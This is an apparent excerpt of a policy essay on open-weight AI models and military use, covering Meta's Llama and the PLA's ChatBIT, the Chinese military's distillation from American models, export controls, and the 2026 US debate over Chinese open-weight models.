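US forces probably still use Llama somewhere, but it is not prominent among the models the Pentagon talks about. GenAI.mil, the department's main AI portal, opened in December 2025 with Google's Gemini. *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department added Grok and ChatGPT on 31 August 2026. Meta is also not among the eight companies that signed agreements in May to supply the Pentagon's classified networks (DefenseScoop, *DOD expands its classified AI work with 8 companies*, 2026).

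In *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, called it a mistake that the Pentagon had been "solely reliant on one model", meaning Anthropic's Claude. That can't be strictly accurate if Defense Llama was still running on classified networks, but it suggests that few people depended on Defense Llama. In May, a year and a half after Clegg's post, Michael had also spoken of open source as a new effort at the department.

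The best evidence of continued use comes from Scale AI. Its February 2026 product page, *Fine-Tuned LLMs for Defense*, still offered custom models built on Llama 3 in Donovan, although the title no longer included the name Defense Llama. Collins (2025) reported a five-year Pentagon agreement worth $100 million that included access to Donovan. Bloomberg Government's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Wins $500 Million Defense Department Deal* (2026) describes a fivefold increase in May 2026. These sums don't measure Llama use, because Donovan can also run other companies' models. Meta has a financial interest in them either way because it acquired 49% of Scale in 2025, according to Militarnyi's *Meta-Backed Scale AI Awarded $500 Million Contract to Digitize the Pentagon*.

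Llama is also older now, and it has competition. CSET's *OpenAI's Open-Weight Models Are Coming to the US Military* (2025), a notice from a research center at Georgetown University, describes significant interest among the military and its contractors in models that OpenAI had released for download. Meta has moved on to a new family of models called Muse, only some of which are open.

The first, Muse Spark, was closed, which *Life After Llama* called a pivot away from Meta's open-weights strategy. Meta partly reversed course in August 2026 with Muse Glimmer. Futurum Group's *Meta Reopens Its Models* points out that Glimmer's license has no acceptable use annex. This means neither a NATO army nor a PLA institute has to ask Meta for an exception to fine-tune the model for military work.

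In October Meta released the weights of a much larger model, Muse Spark Open, which Meta says can run on two Apple desktop computers. Lambert (2026) reports in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that this time users must accept an acceptable use policy, the same kind of document Meta used to ban military use of Llama, and that companies with revenue above $20 million a month need a separate license to deploy the model in products. Lambert expects many users to ignore the terms and Meta to pursue only egregious violations.

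Meta's strongest models, Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full, are closed, and Kitson (2026) reports in *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* that Meta wants to keep Muse Wonder proprietary. An allied defense ministry can't download and keep these models the way Kaplan had recommended with Llama. It would need an agreement with Meta, which could refuse or set conditions.

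## The argument over open weights and adversaries, November 2024 to December 2026

In July 2024, before Reuters reported on ChatBIT, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency, reviewed how open weights could help a hostile military. The review's section on foreign rivals, *Geopolitical Considerations*, describes how a rival could adapt an American model for target recognition, combat simulation or drone swarms without paying to train one. The rival's engineers could run the model on their own computers, without the American developer seeing, and learn from its design. Published weights could also undercut US limits on chip exports, because the developer has already done the part of the work that needs the most chips.

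NTIA also saw advantages in open weights. Countries that can download American models may not build their own or adopt a rival's, which would give the United States more say over how the world uses AI. The agency called the marginal risk unknown, meaning it couldn't say how much open weights add to what a rival's military could do without them. It recommended that the government monitor open models but not restrict them for now.

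The ChatBIT story gave both sides of the open-weights debate an example. Cheung called license bans on military use "paper tigers", because nobody could enforce them against the PLA, and asked for more oversight of open models. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University, told Reuters he saw no way to keep China out, since its best scientists worked so closely with America's. Meta replied that a single outdated model was irrelevant when China was already investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Clegg made his argument for an American standard three days later.

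ChatBIT is evidence for restricting open weights only if the PLA got Llama because Meta released it, had no equally good alternative, and would have gone without if Meta had kept the weights private.

### Access and alternatives

The researchers could fine-tune LLaMA-13B only because the weights had left Meta's machines, either with Meta's approval or through the leak. Meta's attempt to limit access lasted only a week, so a developer that wants to keep weights from a foreign military probably has to keep them from nearly all outsiders.

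The claim that the PLA had no substitute is much weaker. In August 2022, Tsinghua University and the Chinese company Zhipu began offering researchers the weights of GLM-130B, a model ten times the size of LLaMA-13B. They released the small ChatGLM-6B in March 2023. Baichuan-13B followed in July 2023. It was the same size as LLaMA-13B but trained on more text, much of it Chinese. Alibaba released its first Qwen models that August and September, and DeepSeek released a 67-billion-parameter model in November, seven months before the ChatBIT paper.

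Zhang's group was already using the name ChatBIT in 2023, so it may have picked its base model that spring, when LLaMA-13B was hard to beat at its size. In that case, Meta's release saved the group some months. By that summer, Chinese companies could supply anything the release had given the PLA.

At least one military supplier had access to both Llama and the Chinese model ChatGLM and used ChatGLM. Haver describes a "military large model" from DataExa, a company that counts PLA theater commands among its clients. DataExa's development platform included Llama, ChatGLM and BLOOM, a model from the international BigScience project. In a promotional video from November 2023, its chatbot for intelligence analysts ran on ChatGLM.

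One could reasonably object that the Chinese substitutes themselves owed something to Meta. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, told NTIA that leading Chinese laboratories had used Llama's architecture and training process to reach similar performance. But Meta had described much of the architecture and process in its paper, so keeping the weights private would not have hidden those details.

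### What the PLA used next

In a study that Recorded Future published in June 2025, Haver looked far beyond ChatBIT and judged it very likely that the PLA and China's defense industry had built intelligence tools with models from Meta, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba, among others. A patent application from the PLA's National University of Defense Technology for processing satellite imagery repeatedly mentions two small Llama models. A research institute of the arms maker NORINCO chose ChatGLM for a more ambitious design, although the institute's colleagues had studied Llama 2 for simulated troops. The institute's patent describes fine-tuning ChatGLM on reports from human sources, intercepted signals, satellite data and public material.

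DeepSeek overtook the others after releasing its R1 model in January 2025. The first military procurement documents that mention the company date from February. By late May, Haver had counted more than 150 references to it, well ahead of ChatGLM or Qwen, although some were to the same documents. TRS, a Chinese software company, reported it had supplied an open-source intelligence model built on DeepSeek to several defense departments and to the National University of Defense Technology.

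The study is better evidence of interest than of use. Haver did not check the technical claims in the patents and advertisements. She found hundreds of likely references to generative AI in procurement records, but only three likely cases of the military or its suppliers buying or seeking it for intelligence work, plus fifteen she couldn't confirm. She also cautions that adoption might not help the PLA, because commanders who trust an inaccurate model, or one trained to agree with the Communist Party, could end up with worse intelligence than before.

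### Learning from closed models

Keeping a model's weights private doesn't stop others from training another model on its answers. In distillation, a developer asks a strong "teacher" model many questions, saves the answers and trains a smaller "student" model on them. The developer needs an account with the teacher's owner, either their own or someone else's, but doesn't need the teacher's weights.

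A civilian example shows how little data this can take. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters report, describes a project at Shanghai Jiao Tong University in November 2024. Researchers selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them with another OpenAI model and assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages. They used these to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, a Chinese model with open weights, so the project needed no American weights.

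Military researchers have done similar work. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) carries a summer 2026 Reuters review of more than 80 Chinese papers and patents. Cheung had analyzed over 60 of them for the Jamestown Foundation, and Reuters added about two dozen more. In one case, researchers at PLA Unit 96941, which works on military intelligence and cyberwarfare, wanted a model for sensitive source code but considered outside models unsuitable for classified material. They had OpenAI's GPT-3.5 summarize software code and used the summaries to train a domestic model that could run entirely inside military networks. At the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, researchers used Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a program that monitors social media.

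Some of the 80 papers concern distillation in general, which is also a standard way to shrink a model for weaker hardware, so the figure is not a count of military systems copied from American models. Reuters describes one paper from the National University of Defense Technology on fitting an image-processing model onto drones and one from the Academy of Military Science on recognizing targets at sea, but it names no American teacher model for either.

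Anthropic told Reuters that it doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China and monitors for violations. It added that a distilled model may lose the original's safeguards. OpenAI and China's foreign ministry did not respond. China has rejected such accusations in general, accusing Washington of AI "hegemonism" and arguing that American companies do the same.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese models. A US official told Reuters that distillation on an industrial scale was the main reason they had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms and data (AsiaOne has both accounts). Either way, the military papers indicate that even if Meta had never released Llama, PLA researchers could have used the answers of closed American models to train a Chinese one.

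### The case for withholding weights

Supporters of restrictions can accept all of this and still argue that closed models are safer, because a company can cut off a user's access to a closed model but not to weights the user has already downloaded. OpenAI made this argument to NTIA. It had worked with Microsoft to disrupt several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. If the weights had been public, OpenAI wrote, the groups could have run the models on their own hardware without going through the company. But NTIA concluded from the same case that adversaries may use closed models even when open ones are available.

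OpenAI is right about future access. A closed developer can also make copying harder. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Anthropic stopped users from editing earlier parts of a conversation, which limits one way of extracting the model's reasoning. But a developer cannot recall answers that a laboratory has already saved, just as it cannot recall downloaded weights. The laboratory still gets less from saved answers than from a download, because distillation transfers selected skills to a weaker model, whereas a download delivers the whole model at once.

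The other argument for restrictions is that ChatBIT is poor evidence about the risks of open weights, because its base model was too weak to do much harm in anyone's hands and newer models could do more. According to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026), an American AI developer reported in September 2026 that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyberattack tools on its own. The model performed at about the level of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone can remove the Zhipu model's safeguards for a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

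This is good evidence that open weights can be dangerous, but it gives little support to the claim that American restrictions would keep such weights from the PLA, since a Chinese company released them. Withholding an American model puts a rival at a disadvantage only while the model is better than anything the rival can build or download. That was true of LLaMA-13B for a few months at most. Withholding would matter far more for the strongest models from OpenAI and Anthropic, which neither company has released for download.

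### US policy on published weights

American export rules have never treated the publication of weights as an export to the PLA. The regulations exclude technology and software that someone has published, meaning made available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. The special rules against supplying foreign militaries apply only to items that the regulations cover, so they don't reach published weights either. (Whether LLaMA-13B counted as published in February 2023 is arguable, because Meta gave it only to approved applicants.)

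In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration issued a rule on AI "diffusion", the spread of advanced chips and models abroad. For the first time, exporters would need licenses for certain model weights, namely those of closed models trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, over a thousand times the computing used to train LLaMA-13B. The rule exempted published weights. It also exempted any closed model less capable than the best open one, since there is little point in withholding a model from a rival that can download a better one.

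The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule, two days before companies had to start complying. This did not affect models like Llama, which the rule had not restricted. In July 2025 the administration endorsed open models in its AI Action Plan, arguing that they had geostrategic value because they could become global standards. Clegg had made much the same case eight months earlier. The administration also promised a supportive environment for open models but left each developer to decide what to release.

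The government has since shown that it is willing to control closed models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes a Commerce Department order of 12 June 2026 that required Anthropic to get a license to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic couldn't verify every user's nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for all its customers worldwide. No company could disable a model this way after publishing its weights. Khawam argues that export controls can still reduce the risks of open weights if the government applies them at the right points. The most obvious point is before release, when the developer still has the only copy.

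### Chinese models in American companies

In 2024 Washington worried that China's military was using American weights, and by the summer of 2026 it was also worried about American companies using Chinese ones.

The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, over 200 times as many as LLaMA-13B, on 27 July 2026. Xinhua's *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models* (2026) reports that the independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it third in the world, behind Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Xinhua is Chinese state media and has an interest in promoting Chinese models, but its figures for the wider trend also come from outside China. Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over the past year on Hugging Face, an American platform. Singapore's government-backed AI program built its latest regional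 model on Qwen. The Trump administration alleged that Moonshot had used distillation to build Kimi K3, which Moonshot denied.

Officials looked for a response. The Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List, the government's list of foreign organizations subject to special export restrictions. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) relays an Axios report from July that the administration was weighing limits on government purchases and security warnings instead of an outright ban. A month later a ban was under consideration despite objections from Nvidia and other companies, according to Hess (2026), in *US still pinning down AI approach*. By mid-October, Zhou reports, the administration had neither imposed a general ban nor put any Chinese open-weight developer on the Entity List over distillation. (Zhipu was on the list already.)

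More than 200 companies and organizations, including Meta, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint letter dated 24 July that argues for openness. Anthropic did not sign. The signatories concede that developers cannot control weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders against cyberattacks need models as capable as the attackers', and that many outside researchers will find more faults than one company can. They also ask lawmakers not to confuse ordinary distillation with the unlawful extraction of value from closed models.

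The point about defenders is strong for flaws that someone can repair quickly and weaker for other military uses. A better open model may help a bank find a hole in its software, but it doesn't obviously protect anyone from an army that plans its operations better. The letter never mentions China, so it doesn't address what a foreign military might do with an American release. OpenAI's signature is notable because the company had told NTIA how useful closed weights were against state hackers. By 2026 it had released open models of its own.

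On 20 November two Republican committee chairs in the House of Representatives, John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, published a report on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. They had begun their investigation in April. The House Select Committee on China announced the report in *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the companies used Chinese models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. DoorDash had signed the July letter.

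The chairs found that companies chose Chinese models because they were cheap, easy to customize and nearly as good as the best, and that no American open model competed on both price and performance. They compared this to Huawei's network equipment, which small American carriers bought because it was affordable and worked. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. They thought AI could be worse, because a model can be copied, renamed and built into other products until nobody knows where it came from. The House Homeland Security Committee cites South Korea as a warning. A hacker breached several large banks and other financial institutions there in the early autumn. Public reports said the hacker had used a Chinese-made tool running on a DeepSeek model.

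The Huawei comparison fits the risk of hidden flaws better than the risk of dependence. A company that fine-tunes a Chinese model may keep a weakness or bias that ordinary tests miss, just as ChatBIT would have kept any fault in LLaMA-13B. The chairs warn that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models, but Beijing can't take back weights that Airbnb has already downloaded. It could withhold later models, and American users would then have to switch or fall behind. The South Korean case also concerns an attacker's choice of tools, which American companies wouldn't change by giving up DeepSeek.

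Most of the chairs' 12 recommendations concern American use of Chinese models. The chairs want to bar these models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to have companies list the AI components in their products. They also want an American open-weight initiative, because they see American open weights as something the country lacks, whereas critics of Llama in 2024 had seen them as helping the PLA. CNAS (2026) similarly says the global spread of Chinese open weights gives Beijing leverage, even when nobody there uses it.

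The recommendations have no force unless Congress or the administration adopts them, and industry is already lobbying. On 2 December, the Business Software Alliance urged lawmakers to keep open-weight models available, arguing that they lower the cost of AI across the economy (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).
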